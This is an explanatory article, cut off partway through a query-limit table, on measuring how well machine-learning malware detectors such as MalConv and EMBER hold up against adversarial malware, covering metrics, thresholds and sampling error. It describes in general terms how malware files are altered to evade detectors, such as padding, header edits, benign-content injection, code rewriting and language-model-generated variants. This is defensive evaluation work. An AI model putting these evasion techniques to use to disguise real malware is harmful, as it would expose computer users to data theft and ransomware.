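# Testing deep-learning malware detectors with adversarial malware: what recall under attack measures

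## What do malware detectors look at, and what is an adversarial sample?

Malware is software that harms the people whose computers run it, for example by stealing their data, encrypting their files for ransom or giving a stranger control of the machine. A malware detector is a program that classifies a file as malicious or harmless. Antivirus companies long relied on signatures, which are hand-written patterns that match malware their analysts have already studied. A signature usually covers one small family of malware, and Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* that it tends to miss a new program even when that program does the same thing. Developers therefore also train machine-learning models on large numbers of malicious and harmless files, hoping the models will recognise malware no analyst has seen.

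Malware authors respond to detectors, however, and a model that catches most of today's malware may miss a file altered to evade it. To test for this, researchers alter known malware to try to evade the detector while keeping the malware working, then count how many of the altered files the detector still flags. Recall is the share of malicious files that a detector flags. Recall under attack is measured on the altered files, and clean recall is measured on malware that has not been altered for the test.

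### Judging a file with and without running it

Static analysis examines a file's bytes, structure and metadata without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the file in a sandbox, an isolated environment with monitoring tools, and records which system functions the program calls, which files it touches and which network connections it opens.

Running a program can reveal behaviour that a static detector misses. Many malware authors use packing, which compresses or encrypts most of a program until it unpacks itself in memory, leaving a static detector little to examine. Other malware downloads its harmful part only after it starts. However, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) note in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* that one run follows only one path through the program, that sandboxes cut runs short to save computing time, and that some malware recognises a sandbox and delays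 or suppresses its harmful behaviour. The sandbox may also differ from the machine the malware was built for. Dynamic models are also slower, often needing several seconds per file, while a static model needs a fraction of a second.

Static analysis is the most common method. *On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 representative systems, of which 11 use static analysis, four use dynamic analysis and one uses both. Commercial products are commonly thought to apply signatures, a static model and a dynamic model in sequence, although their makers disclose little. Tests with altered malware mostly target the static model, partly because researchers lack effective ways to attack the dynamic one. Ponte and colleagues limited their attacks to signatures and static models for that reason.

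### The layout of a Windows program

Most of these tests use Windows programs, which are stored in the Portable Executable (PE) format. A PE file starts with a DOS header and a small DOS program, both kept for compatibility with older systems. The DOS header ends with a pointer to the PE header, which gives details such as the type of processor the program needs and the number of sections in the file. The "optional" header follows, and is required despite its name because it holds the address of the first instruction to run. The section table then lists each section's name, size, position in the file and place in memory. The sections contain compiled code (usually in a section named .text), data, resources such as icons, and the list of imports, which are the functions the program uses from Windows and other libraries. Any bytes after the last section form the overlay, which the Windows loader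 ignores. Because the headers point to everything else, the contents can be in almost any order without changing what the program does.

### MalConv: a network that reads raw bytes

MalConv, introduced by Raff and colleagues, is the standard example of a raw-byte detector. It has no built-in definition of a header or an import. It takes up to about two million bytes, pads shorter files with a special symbol, truncates longer ones, and computes a score in four steps.

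The embedding first replaces each byte with eight numbers that the network learns in training. Byte 65 is no closer in meaning to 66 than to 200, so the raw byte values (0 to 255) would be a misleading input.

A gated convolution then divides the file into non-overlapping windows of 500 bytes. In each window, 128 filters each compute how strongly a learned pattern is present. A parallel set of filters produces gates, which are values between 0 and 1. The network multiplies each response by its gate, so it can weaken a response in one context and keep it in another.

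Global max pooling keeps, for each filter, only its strongest response anywhere in the file. If $g_f(w_j)$ is the output of filter $f$ on window $j$, the network retains

$$m_f = \max_j g_f(w_j)$$

and discards the rest. Finally, fully connected layers, in which every input feeds every output, combine the 128 retained numbers into one score between 0 and 1.

Raff and colleagues took the maximum because an average over the whole file would hide a small amount of malicious code injected into an otherwise ordinary program. But then at most 128 windows, or 64,000 bytes, determine the score of a file that may be two million bytes long, and the network ignores where those windows are. Content anywhere in the file that scores strongly as harmless can therefore displace the windows that indicate malware.

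With 400,000 training files, MalConv reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on malicious and on harmless files) of 88.1% and 89.6% on two test sets from different sources. Training on two million files raised this to 94.0% and 90.9%. Raff and colleagues also examined 224 files and found that 58% to 61% of the windows that drove the score lay in the PE header. MalConv therefore relied on the header less than earlier byte-based models, which drew nearly all their information from it, but it still relied heavily on a small part of the file. Later networks have varied the input length and the number of layers, and work on raw bytes has since moved towards transformers, the architecture behind large language models, according to the literature review in *Bytes to Threats* (2026).

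### EMBER: measurements that experts chose

A feature-based detector starts from a list of measurements instead. The usual list comes from Anderson and Roth (2018), in *EMBER*, a public dataset that the security company Endgame released with features from 1.1 million Windows files. It has eight groups of features. Five require a program to parse the file:

- general information, such as file size and the number of imports
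- fields from the headers
- the names of imported functions
- the names of exported functions, which the file offers to other programs
- the name, size and other properties of each section

Three more features can be computed for any file: a count of each byte value, statistics on the file's text strings, and a table that relates byte values to entropy. Entropy measures how random a stretch of bytes looks, and it is high in the compressed or encrypted parts of a program.

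Code then converts all of this into a fixed row of numbers, 2,351 of them in the original version. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) updated the list, which now has 2,568 numbers, including measurements of digital signatures and of parser errors on malformed files.

The model that takes these numbers as input is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the numbers (is this section larger than a certain size?) and outputs a small positive or negative contribution. Training adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and the score is the sum of their contributions. Anderson and Roth used 100 trees with default settings. On a laptop, feature extraction took 20 hours and training took three. MalConv, which they trained on the same underlying files, took ten days on two graphics processors and did slightly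 worse.

The EMBER model is still the usual point of comparison. Joyce and colleagues count more than 600 citations of the original EMBER dataset, and its successor covers 3.2 million files from late 2023 to the end of 2024.

### From a score to a verdict

Neither model says "malware" outright. Each gives a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the detector calls a file malicious. A flagged malicious file is a true positive. A flagged harmless file is a false positive, and a malicious file that passes is a false negative. From the counts come the two rates on which everything else rests:

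$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{all malicious files}} \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{\text{false positives}}{\text{all harmless files}}$$

FPR stands for false positive rate. Recall is also called true positive rate or detection rate. Anderson and Roth tested their tree model on 100,000 malicious and 100,000 harmless files, all from later months than the training files. The counts below are calculated from the rates they reported.

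| Threshold | Malware flagged | Malware missed | Harmless files flagged | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.871 | about 92,990 | about 7,010 | under 100 | 92.99% | under 0.1% |
| Lower, for an FPR of 1% | about 98,200 | about 1,800 | under 1,000 | 98.2% | under 1% |

The lower threshold catches about 5,200 more malicious files but raises up to 900 more false alarms. Harmless files are far more common than malware on a working computer, so even a low FPR can produce many false alarms. A company that scans a million harmless files would face up to 10,000 false alarms at an FPR of 1% and up to 1,000 at 0.1%. Joyce and colleagues write that many detection tasks need an FPR below 0.1%. On the same test files, MalConv caught 92.2% of the malware at an FPR of 0.1% and 97.3% at 1%.

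A recall figure therefore means little without its FPR, especially under attack. An attacker only has to bring a file's score below the threshold, so a higher threshold requires a smaller drop. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Windows detectors, sets every threshold at an FPR of 1%, except for a group of models whose design does not allow it.

The test files affect recall as much as the threshold does. Anderson and Roth called their dataset relatively easy because they accepted a file as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus vendors had flagged it. The successor dataset requires detection by only five or more unrelated products and adds other kinds of file. A tree model trained and tested on it reaches 94.48% recall at an FPR of 1%, and the difference from 98.2% is due more to the files than to the models.

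### Adversarial samples and what the attacker can see

An adversarial malware sample is a malicious file that somebody has altered to lower a detector's score without changing what the file does. Ponte and colleagues call Windows files of this kind "adversarial EXEmples". Newly written malware that happens to score low does not count, because the test starts from a particular file and changes it to lower its score.

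How well this works depends on what the attacker can see, and studies distinguish three levels of access.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the detector, including its internal values. If the detector is a neural network, the attacker can use these values to calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change in each part of the input would affect the score. Defenders can always run this test on their own model, and it comes closest to a worst case. It does not suit tree models, whose scores change in jumps and so give no gradient to follow.

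A query attack needs only the detector's output. The attacker submits a version of the file, reads the score or verdict, and uses it to choose the next version. Tests cap the number of attempts; EXE-Bench allows 500 per file.

In a transfer attack, the attacker optimises the file against another detector, perhaps one they trained themselves, without using the target's outputs, and then tries the result on the target. Query and transfer attacks work on any kind of model, and EXE-Bench, which ranks neural networks and a tree model together, uses only these two.

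### Why malware is harder to alter than a picture

Most of the ideas behind these attacks come from image recognition, where small changes to many pixels can make a network misclassify a photograph while a person sees no difference. Programs cannot be altered so freely. Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, explain that neighbouring bytes depend on one another, so changing a single value may disable the program or stop it from loading. If inserted bytes make a section grow, the header and the section table must also change to match.

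In a feature-based detector, it is easy to change the 2,351 numbers that the tree model takes as input, but the new numbers may not correspond to any program that could exist. Researchers call this a feature-space attack, while a problem-space attack changes the program itself and produces a real file. To get a real file, testers look for parts of the format that Windows does not use, such as the overlay, or for changes that do not stop Windows from loading the file. Even then, they have to check that the malware still works, whereas they can check an altered picture by looking at it.

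### The first test on raw bytes

*Adversarial Malware Binaries* (Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues, 2018) showed that these obstacles did not protect MalConv. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had attacked a malware detector at the byte level before. They gathered 9,195 malicious and 4,000 harmless files and rebuilt the network with an input of one million bytes, half the original length. They trained it on half of the files and tested it on the other half, three times with different splits. Clean recall averaged 84.68%, with a standard deviation of almost 12 points, so the detector was not strong or consistent even before the attack. They counted any file scoring at least 0.5 as malware, rather than choosing a threshold to meet a target FPR.

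The experiment used 200 pieces of malware drawn at random from the test files, with up to 10,000 bytes added after the end of each, about 1% of what the network reads. The program never uses these bytes, so its behaviour does not change. Random bytes had little effect, but when a white-box attack chose the bytes using the gradient, 60% of the files passed as harmless. The random bytes serve as a control, showing that the content of the added bytes misled the network, rather than the extra length.

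Kolosnjaji and colleagues wrote that their figure might be too high because their dataset was small and their input was shorter. They also wrote that it might be too low because they had changed the end of the file, where the network is least sensitive.

Suciu and colleagues then rebuilt the attack, with one known difference in how the network pads short files, and none of their altered files evaded detection. They also tried a quicker white-box attack that added 10,000 bytes as well. It succeeded on 1% of files against a MalConv trained on about 8,600 files, 33% against one trained on the EMBER training set, and 71% against one trained on 12.5 million files, so more training data made the network easier to fool by this method. They think that the network trained on the most data had learned more about sequences of bytes, which gives an attack based on a single gradient calculation more to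 exploit, while the one trained on the least had memorised its training files. The 60% is best read as a result for one small network and one attack. The weakness persisted with a training set of industrial size, and Suciu and colleagues trace it to the pooling step, where added windows can displace the original ones.

Since then the tests have grown from one network and 200 files to the 30 detectors and 5,000 malware files of EXE-Bench.

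## How is recall under attack calculated?

Two teams can run the same attack on the same detector and publish different figures, because they disagree about which files to count. Instead of recall under attack, which counts the altered files that the detector still flags, many studies report the evasion rate. Ebrahimi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Binary Black-box Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Static Malware Detectors*, define it as

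$$\text{evasion rate} = \frac{|E \cap F|}{N}$$

where $E$ is the set of altered files that the detector passes as harmless, $F$ is the set of altered files that still work, and $N$ is the number of malware files given to the attack. Only a file in both sets counts as an evasion. Hu, Ebrahimi and Chen (2021), in *Single-Shot Black-Box Adversarial Attacks Against Malware Detectors*, call this the most common measure in the field, but other papers use the same name for different calculations.

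### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 1,000 malware files and sets the detector's threshold for a false positive rate of 1%. The detector catches 900 of the files, so clean recall is 90%. The tester alters only those 900, because the detector already misses the other 100. After the attack, 540 of the 900 score below the threshold, but 140 of those 540 no longer run. That leaves 400 working files that got past the detector, 360 that it still flags, and the 100 it never caught.

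| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean recall | 900 / 1,000 | 90% |
| Recall under attack, broken files count as evasions | 360 / 1,000 | 36% |
| Recall under attack, broken files count as failed attacks | (360 + 140) / 1,000 | 50% |
| Evasion rate over all files | 400 / 1,000 | 40% |
| Evasion rate over files first caught | 400 / 900 | 44% |
| Evasion rate over files first caught, breakage ignored | 540 / 900 | 60% |

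Recall under attack is 36% if the 140 broken files count as evasions and 50% if they count as failed attacks. The first method overstates the danger because it treats a program that will not start as a success for the attacker. The second is closer to what a defender cares about, but its 50% includes 140 files that the detector did not flag. A tester can also drop the broken files, which gives 360 out of 860, or 42%. An attacker whose file breaks can try a different change, so even the 50% holds only for the attempts the tester made.

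The recall of 50% and the evasion rate of 40% do not add up to 100% because the detector missed 100 files before any attack. Subtracting a published evasion rate from 100% therefore overestimates recall under attack whenever the detector misses some files without an attack.

### What the evasion rate divides by

*A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023) discards every file that the detector already misclassified and divides by the number left. Its formula does not account for whether the altered files work, so it would give 60% for the example unless the tester had removed the broken files first. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) divides by the number of files submitted to the detector. That gives 40% if only working files count as successes, and 54% if broken files count too.

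*PhantomCall* (2026), which presents an attack on malware detectors, reports two rates: the share of first-detected files that evade, and the share of successful evasions that keep their original behaviour. In the example these are 60% and 74% (400 of 540), and multiplying them gives the 44% in the table. A reader can then convert the result into recall:

$$\text{recall under attack} = \text{clean recall} \times (1 - e)$$

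where $e$ is the evasion rate over files first caught, with broken files counted as failed attacks. Here it gives 90% × (1 − 0.444) = 50%.

The conversion matters when detectors differ in clean recall. Suppose another detector catches 600 of the 1,000 files and the attack makes it miss 120 of those. Its evasion rate over files first caught is 20%, compared with 44% for the detector in the example, yet it catches fewer files under attack (480 compared with 500). A detector that catches only the most obvious malware can have a low evasion rate because it already missed the files that were easier to disguise, and the rate excludes them.

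Ebrahimi and colleagues kept only malware that all three of their target detectors recognised, and they excluded files that did not work after being altered. After these exclusions, the different versions of the evasion rate give the same figure. But clean recall on such a set is 100% by construction, so the results do not show how much malware these detectors would stop in practice. Ebrahimi and colleagues also calculated a stricter rate, which counts a file only if it evades all three detectors at once. On average, 38.78% of files did so, while the average evasion rate against each detector separately was at least 72%.

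When a test set mixes altered and unaltered malware, its recall combines clean recall and recall under attack. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* calls the original test files plus altered copies of the malicious ones an "adversarial test set". If every file in the worked example had an altered copy, the detector would flag 900 of the 1,000 originals and 360 of the 1,000 copies. Recall on all 2,000 files would be 63%, which hides the drop from 90% on the originals to 36% on the copies.

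Precision, the share of flagged files that are malware, can even rise when altered copies are added to the original files. With 1,000 harmless files and an FPR of 1%, the detector raises ten false alarms on either set. Precision is 900 out of 910 (98.9%) on the original files and 1,260 out of 1,270 (99.2%) on the mixed set, because the altered copies add correct detections but no false alarms.

Some files make the detector itself fail, for example because it cannot extract features from them. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte and colleagues left such files out of the count. They reasoned that labelling them all malicious would inflate the false positive rate, and labelling them all harmless would lower recall. A working product can't leave them out, because it has to allow or block every file.

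### Setting the false positive rate first

Recall under attack depends on the threshold as well as on the attack, because a lower threshold catches some of the files that would otherwise evade detection. A lower threshold also causes more false alarms, which testers cannot measure with malware alone. A malware-only test would give the top rank to a useless detector that labels every file malware. Testers therefore also need harmless files, and they need to set every detector's threshold for the same false positive rate (FPR) before comparing recall.

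Tests on unaltered files can hide how much the threshold matters. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) cites a detector of malicious PDF files whose developers found that moving the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 barely affected accuracy, because most unaltered files score very close to 0 or 1. Under attack, even a slight change in the threshold significantly changed how hard the detector was to evade. This makes sense because an attacker who stops as soon as a file passes leaves it just below the threshold, where a slightly lower threshold would catch it.

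The valid procedure is to choose the threshold on a validation set, which is a separate batch of files, and then report both the recall and the FPR that result on the test set. The test set stands in for files the detector will scan after release, and nobody can tune a threshold on those in advance. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, found that all the earlier malware detection studies they knew of either picked the threshold from the test results or did not explain how they picked it. Picking it from the test results can change recall at a given FPR by more than 30% in relative terms, and the error generally grows as the FPR falls.

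Nguyen and colleagues demonstrated the valid procedure on a public dataset of 20 million files from the security company Sophos. They compared five tree models with five neural networks, averaging the scores within each group. None of the malware was altered, so they measured clean recall.

| Target FPR | Trees: actual FPR | Trees: recall | Networks: actual FPR | Networks: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
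| 1% | 1.18% | 80.6% | 0.87% | 97.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.149% | 52.6% | 0.097% | 94.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.0043% | 23.0% | 0.0089% | 90.2% |
| 0.001% | 0.00039% | 9.9% | 0.00042% | 80.2% |

The trees exceeded the target false positive rate (FPR) at 1% and 0.1%, even though Nguyen and colleagues aimed for nine-tenths of each target to leave a margin. The trees and the networks differ in recall by 17 points at a target of 1% and by 70 points at 0.001%, so a comparison at one FPR is a poor guide to how they compare at another.

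To combine recall with a missed target in one number, Nguyen and colleagues subtract the relative overshoot from the recall:

$$C = \text{recall} - \frac{\max(\text{actual FPR} - \text{target FPR},\ 0)}{\text{target FPR}}$$

A detector with 90% recall and an actual false positive rate of 0.11% scores 0.8 if the target rate was 0.1%, and −9.1 if the target rate was 0.01%.

A low FPR also takes many files to measure. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a recall figure is unlikely to be accurate if the number of test files multiplied by the FPR is below 100. Only harmless files can produce false alarms, so, read cautiously, this rule requires 10,000 harmless files at an FPR of 1% and 100,000 at 0.1%. The bottom row of their own table falls short of 100, since its actual rates correspond to 11 false alarms for the trees and 12 for the networks among 2.83 million harmless test files.

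*Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of systems that detect intrusions rather than malware files, shows how much the size of the validation set can matter when the threshold is the highest score of any harmless validation item. If validation and test items are alike, a harmless test item exceeds that threshold with probability $1/(N_{val}+1)$, where $N_{val}$ is the number of harmless validation items. The expected FPR is therefore 0.1% with 999 items and 1% with 99, whatever the quality of the model. For one trained model with the same test scores, using only part of the validation data to set the threshold raised the median number of false positives from 2 to 464.

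Studies also choose different target FPRs. *SLIFER* (2024), which tests a pipeline of several detectors, sets every model in its comparison to a 6.7% FPR because that was the pipeline's rate on the validation data. This is fair within the study, but readers cannot compare its recall figures with those measured at a 1% FPR.

In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte and colleagues built a three-stage detector called OBELISK. They set all 37 configurations to a false-alarm rate of about 1%, but they chose the thresholds from the test results, a practice that Nguyen and colleagues criticise. The resulting error is probably modest, since 1% of the 19,809 harmless test files is about 198 false alarms.

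EXE-Bench exempts certifiable models from its 1% false positive rate. These models classify many pieces or randomly altered copies of a file and take a majority vote. Ponte and colleagues account for the difference in their score for unaltered files, which uses F1. F1 combines recall with precision, so it falls when false alarms rise. The robustness score covers only malware, so a voting model that raises more false alarms may look more robust without any penalty in that score.

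### Several attacks on the same file

An attacker with several attacks available will use whichever works on the file at hand. Worst-case recall takes this into account by counting a file as caught only if every attack tried on it fails:

$$\text{worst-case recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{a}\, c_a(i)$$

Here $c_a(i)$ is 1 if the detector still detects file $i$ after attack $a$, and 0 if the file evades detection. The minimum over the attacks is 0 if any attack succeeds.

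Suppose two attacks each evade the detector on 30 of 100 malware files, with 10 files in common. Recall is 70% under each attack alone. Together the attacks get 20 + 20 + 10 = 50 files past the detector, so worst-case recall is 50%. It would be 70% if both attacks succeeded on the same 30 files, and 40% if they had no file in common. A tester therefore cannot calculate worst-case recall from the separate figures and has to record the outcome for each file under each attack.

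Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls this method attack bundling and compares it with the common practice of listing the error rate under each attack and reporting the highest. In his extreme case, there are as many attacks as files, and each attack works on just one file, which no other attack can disguise. With 1,000 files, the error rate under every attack is 0.1%, so the highest is also 0.1%, yet an attacker who picks the right attack for each file succeeds every time.

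*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also recommends counting per file, though it notes that recall under the single worst attack is often very close to the per-file figure. It says that counting per file keeps testers from concluding that detector A resists attack X better while detector B resists attack Y better. The detectors must still face the same kind of attacker, with the same permitted changes.

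Measured worst-case recall is an upper limit on recall against the best possible attacker, because an attack that wasn't tested might succeed on a file where the tested ones failed. Adding attacks can lower the figure but never raise it. This complicates the comparison of attackers in the OBELISK tests. Ponte and colleagues list three sets of altered files for each attacker who lacks the static model and six for each attacker who has it. If all six go into the worst case, some of the better-informed attackers' extra success comes from having more attempts.

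The calculation also assumes that the attacker can learn which version of a file works. Goodfellow notes that this may not hold when the attacker cannot see the detector's answers, or when a service bans accounts that keep trying. A detector with random steps may also give a different answer when the attacker submits the chosen file again. The OBELISK tests use transfer attacks, so choosing the best version of each file afterwards gives a lower recall than such an attacker could cause. But Ponte and colleagues point out that an attack optimised directly against the whole system would be at least as effective, so their recall figures may be too high for an attacker who can query it.

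Applying two attacks in sequence to one file produces a single new altered file instead of two to choose between. *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* measures such combinations by the percentage increase in evasion rate over the first attack alone. A 900% increase could mean a rise from 1% to 10% or from 10% to 100%, so readers also need the starting rate.

### Detection rate at a budget, and the area under the curve

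Recall under attack also depends on the manipulation budget, the limit on how much of a file an attack may change or add, so a recall figure applies only to the budget at which it was measured. Ebrahimi and colleagues measured the evasion rate in their virus category as they allowed the attack to add more bytes. It was 82.4% with an average of 7.5 KB added, 97.84% with 66 KB and 99.46% with about 299 KB. The counts behind these rates imply an $N$ of 926, although the dataset lists only 659 viruses.

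In EXE-Bench, Ponte and colleagues define the detection rate of a detector $f$ at a budget $\epsilon$ as

$$DR_\epsilon(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x'_i) = 1 \ \text{and}\ d(x_i, x'_i) \le \epsilon\right]$$

where $D$ is the set of altered files, $x_i$ is an original file and $x'_i$ its altered version. The bracket counts 1 if the detector flags the altered file and the file lies within the budget, and 0 otherwise. The distance $d$ is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one file into the other. A comparison position by position would not work, because inserting one byte near the start shifts everything after it.

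Read literally, the formula counts an altered file that exceeds the budget as undetected. Suppose 400 of 1,000 altered files are within the budget and the detector flags 300 of those. The formula gives 30%, although the detector flagged 75% of the files within the budget. The two figures agree only if $D$ contains only files within the budget. Ponte and colleagues describe the rate as covering altered files "computed with a budget ε", which suggests that they mean the 75%.

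They then summarise the whole curve by the area under it:

$$R(f) = \int DR_\epsilon(f)\, d\epsilon$$

In practice, the area is estimated from a selection of attacks and divided by the area a perfect detector would have up to the largest distance seen in any attack on any model. The result ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means the detector catches everything at every budget.

The area is an average of detection rates over budgets, so two detectors with the same area can have different recall at a given budget. Suppose the largest budget is four million bytes. A detector that flags half of the altered files at every budget has an area of 0.5, and so does one that flags every altered file up to two million bytes and none beyond. Against an attacker who adds 100,000 bytes, the first has a recall of 50% and the second 100%. Likewise, the tree model's area of 0.80 in EXE-Bench does not mean that it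 flags 80% of altered malware.

The average also gives every byte of budget the same weight. One attack in EXE-Bench inserts up to 4,096 bytes, about 0.1% of a four-million-byte range, so failures against such small changes hardly affect the score unless the detector also fails against larger ones. Defenders may care a great deal about these failures, since small changes take attackers little effort.

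The scale also depends on the other entries. If someone added an attack that reaches eight million bytes, and the detector with a steady 50% recall flagged 30% of files in the new range, its score would fall from 0.5 to 0.4 even though the detector had not changed.

Ponte and colleagues rejected the area under the curve for their score over time because it does not account for the number of files at each point. In their example, one period has two files and an F1 score of 0, and another has 100 files and an F1 score of 0.8. The area under the curve is 0.4, while weighting by the number of files gives 0.78. The same objection applies to the robustness score when some budgets have far fewer altered files than others.

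### Sampling error

A test uses a sample of malware, and another sample would give a somewhat different recall. For a recall $p$ measured on $n$ files, the usual approximation for the 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The OBELISK attacks used 700 malware files, 100 from each of seven families. A recall of 36% on 700 files has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so it is compatible with a true recall of about 32% to 40%. For the same recall on one family's 100 files, the margin is 9.4 points, which is too wide for most comparisons between families. On the 5,000 files of EXE-Bench, the margin would be 1.3 points.

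When two detectors are tested on the same files, their separate margins of error don't reliably show whether the difference in recall is real. Suppose one detector catches 36% of 700 files and the other catches 40%, or 28 more. If the better detector catches every file the other catches, the margin on the difference is about 1.5 points, and the 4-point lead is clear. If it catches 128 files that the other misses but misses 100 that the other catches, the margin is about 4.2 points, and the lead could be chance. Calculating this margin requires the results for each file, which is another reason to keep them.

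The formula assumes the files are independent draws from the malware of interest. Files from one family are often near-copies, which behave more like one file than like many, so the true margin may be wider. Taking equal numbers of files from each family also means the result describes an equal mix, which may differ from the mix a particular company faces.

The margin also doesn't cover variation in training or in the attack. Many query attacks rely on random choices, so a second run on the same files can give a different result. Kolosnjaji and colleagues tested MalConv on three splits, each with roughly 4,600 unmodified malware files. The formula gives a margin of about one point for each test, but the standard deviation between the splits was almost 12 points.

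## How are the test samples made, and do they still work?

A tester makes an adversarial malware sample by using a search method to choose from a set of changes that leave the program working. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) splits earlier attacks on Windows, PDF and Android detectors into a manipulation (the changes) and an optimiser (the search method), and a tester can replace either one without changing the other. High recall under attack may therefore mean that the detector is strong, or that the tester allowed too few changes or searched them badly.

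### What the manipulations change

The safest changes affect bytes that the system ignores. A Windows file has many of these, including the overlay, the gaps between sections, most of the old DOS header, and labels such as section names. *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020), a survey that also reports its own experiments, collects changes of this kind. Some overwrite existing bytes, and others make room for new ones by enlarging a header or moving later content further into the file. Neither kind changes the program's instructions.

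These changes test whether a detector relies on parts of the file that don't affect what the program does. MalConv relies heavily on the PE header, so a test that alters only the header shows how much of its recall depends on that small area.

Changing different parts of a file also shows how much of it a detector reads. A raw-byte detector that truncates long files doesn't read bytes added past its cut-off, so padding the end of a large file leaves the score unchanged, which a tester could mistake for robustness. Adding content near the front may push some of the original code past the cut-off. If recall falls much further with these additions than with padding at the end, the detector depends heavily on the start of the file.

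Some attacks make larger changes to the malware by adding content taken from harmless programs. The attack in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020) either appends this content to the file or puts it in new sections. Ponte and colleagues' attacks in EXE-Bench range from altering a few bytes to injecting megabytes.

Adding content to a file tests whether a detector averages over the whole file. For example, if a one-megabyte program contains 600 KB of encrypted data, 60% of it looks random. Adding four megabytes of ordinary software lowers that share to 12%, although every malicious byte is still there. Feature-based detectors are vulnerable to this because several EMBER features, such as the byte counts and string statistics, summarise the whole file. Dilution alone should not affect MalConv, but the added windows could displace the original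 ones.

On Android, the added content is usually working code. An Android app is a compressed archive (an APK file) that holds code, resources such as images, and a manifest, which lists the app's components and the permissions it needs. In software transplantation, the attacker takes a component from a harmless app, along with the code it depends on, and puts both into a malicious app.

According to He and colleagues, current query attacks mostly insert harmless-looking features of this sort and leave the malicious ones intact, although hiding the malicious ones could make the attack easier. A detector's recall may therefore be higher against attacks that only add features than against attacks that also hide malicious ones.

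Hiding malicious features usually means rewriting code to do the same thing in a different way. *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* calls a change structural if it affects only the file's layout, and behavioural if it can alter what the program does while running but keeps its purpose. *Phantomware* (2026), which generates malware variants as extra training data, describes methods that insert new sequences of system calls or replace a set of calls with an equivalent one. On Android, *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) renames components, encrypts web addresses and makes some function calls indirectly.

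Changes such as rewriting a function test whether a detector recognises malware by particular names, strings or patterns of calls. They are also more likely to break the program than adding an unused block of bytes, which rarely interferes with anything.

### Searching for a version that evades

Even a short list of permitted changes gives far too many combinations to try them all, so the tester needs a way to choose which ones to try.

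White-box attacks on neural networks can follow the gradient, but this is harder when the input is a program. MalConv represents each byte as eight numbers, and the gradient applies to those numbers, so an attack has to find a real byte whose numbers are close to the target values. For feature-based detectors, the step from a program to its features usually has no gradient. Scano and colleagues get around this for Android apps with a table that records which features each permitted change adds or removes. They then use the gradient to rank the changes.

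Genetic search is one way to run a query attack. It keeps a group of altered versions, scores each one with the detector, then mixes and randomly varies the versions that scored lowest. It stops when a version evades the detector or the queries run out. EXE-Bench uses genetic search, and so do Scano and colleagues when they assume the attacker cannot see inside the detector.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which change to make next, and receives a reward when the detector labels the file harmless. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2021) describes one of the first attacks on malware detectors to come from this method, which altered a few bytes of Windows malware and got past two kinds of tree-based detector. Another method, tree search, treats a series of changes as a path through a tree and makes more attempts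 along the branches that have worked so far. An attack from before 2020 used it to disguise who had written a piece of source code.

Researchers have also used generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces altered samples and another judges them. *Phantomware* describes several such systems, which get labels for the altered samples from the target detector but then count a sample as successful if it evades a surrogate, a model that stands in for the target. The surrogate only approximates the target, so the target may still flag some of those samples. A tester therefore has to submit the finished samples to the target before reporting recall.

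Gradient methods and genetic search, both used before 2025, are still common in newer work. *Tarallo* (2025) adapts a gradient method from image recognition to attack detectors that classify programs by their behaviour. It also measures how many insertions each evasion needs.

A newer method uses language models, which can read and rewrite source code, so a tester can ask for a variant without writing rules for each kind of change. *LLMalMorph* (2025) does this with ten known malicious programs in C and C++, from 230 to 8,031 lines long. Between 59% and 83% of the antivirus engines on VirusTotal, a service that scans each submitted file with dozens of engines, already flagged the originals. The evaluation measures how well the variants evade antivirus engines and machine-learning classifiers, whether they keep their function, and how much human effort they require. The effort matters because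 a generator cannot produce thousands of test files if a person must correct its errors.

A test on ten programs can't give a precise recall figure, since each program accounts for ten percentage points. The method also needs source code, which testers don't have for most malware. For now, these generators are better for checking whether a detector has a particular weakness than for ranking detectors.

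### What the limits stand for

The query limit is how many versions of a file an attacker can try on the detector. Each try takes time and may give the defender a copy of the file. The choice of limit can decide the result. For example, Scano and colleagues report attack success rates that depend on the limit for two query attacks, their own DroidBreaker and the 2023 transplantation attack AdvDroidZero. They tried both on 100 malicious apps that the detector had caught, so each rate is the share of those apps that then evaded it, before any check that the apps still work.

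| Attack and detector, tested on apps from 2020–2022 | 10 queries | 20 queries | 30 queries | 40 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDroidZero against Drebin | 10% | 16% | 27% | 31% |
| DroidBreaker against Drebin | 95% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| DroidBreaker against APIGraph | 66% | 77% | 82% | 85% |

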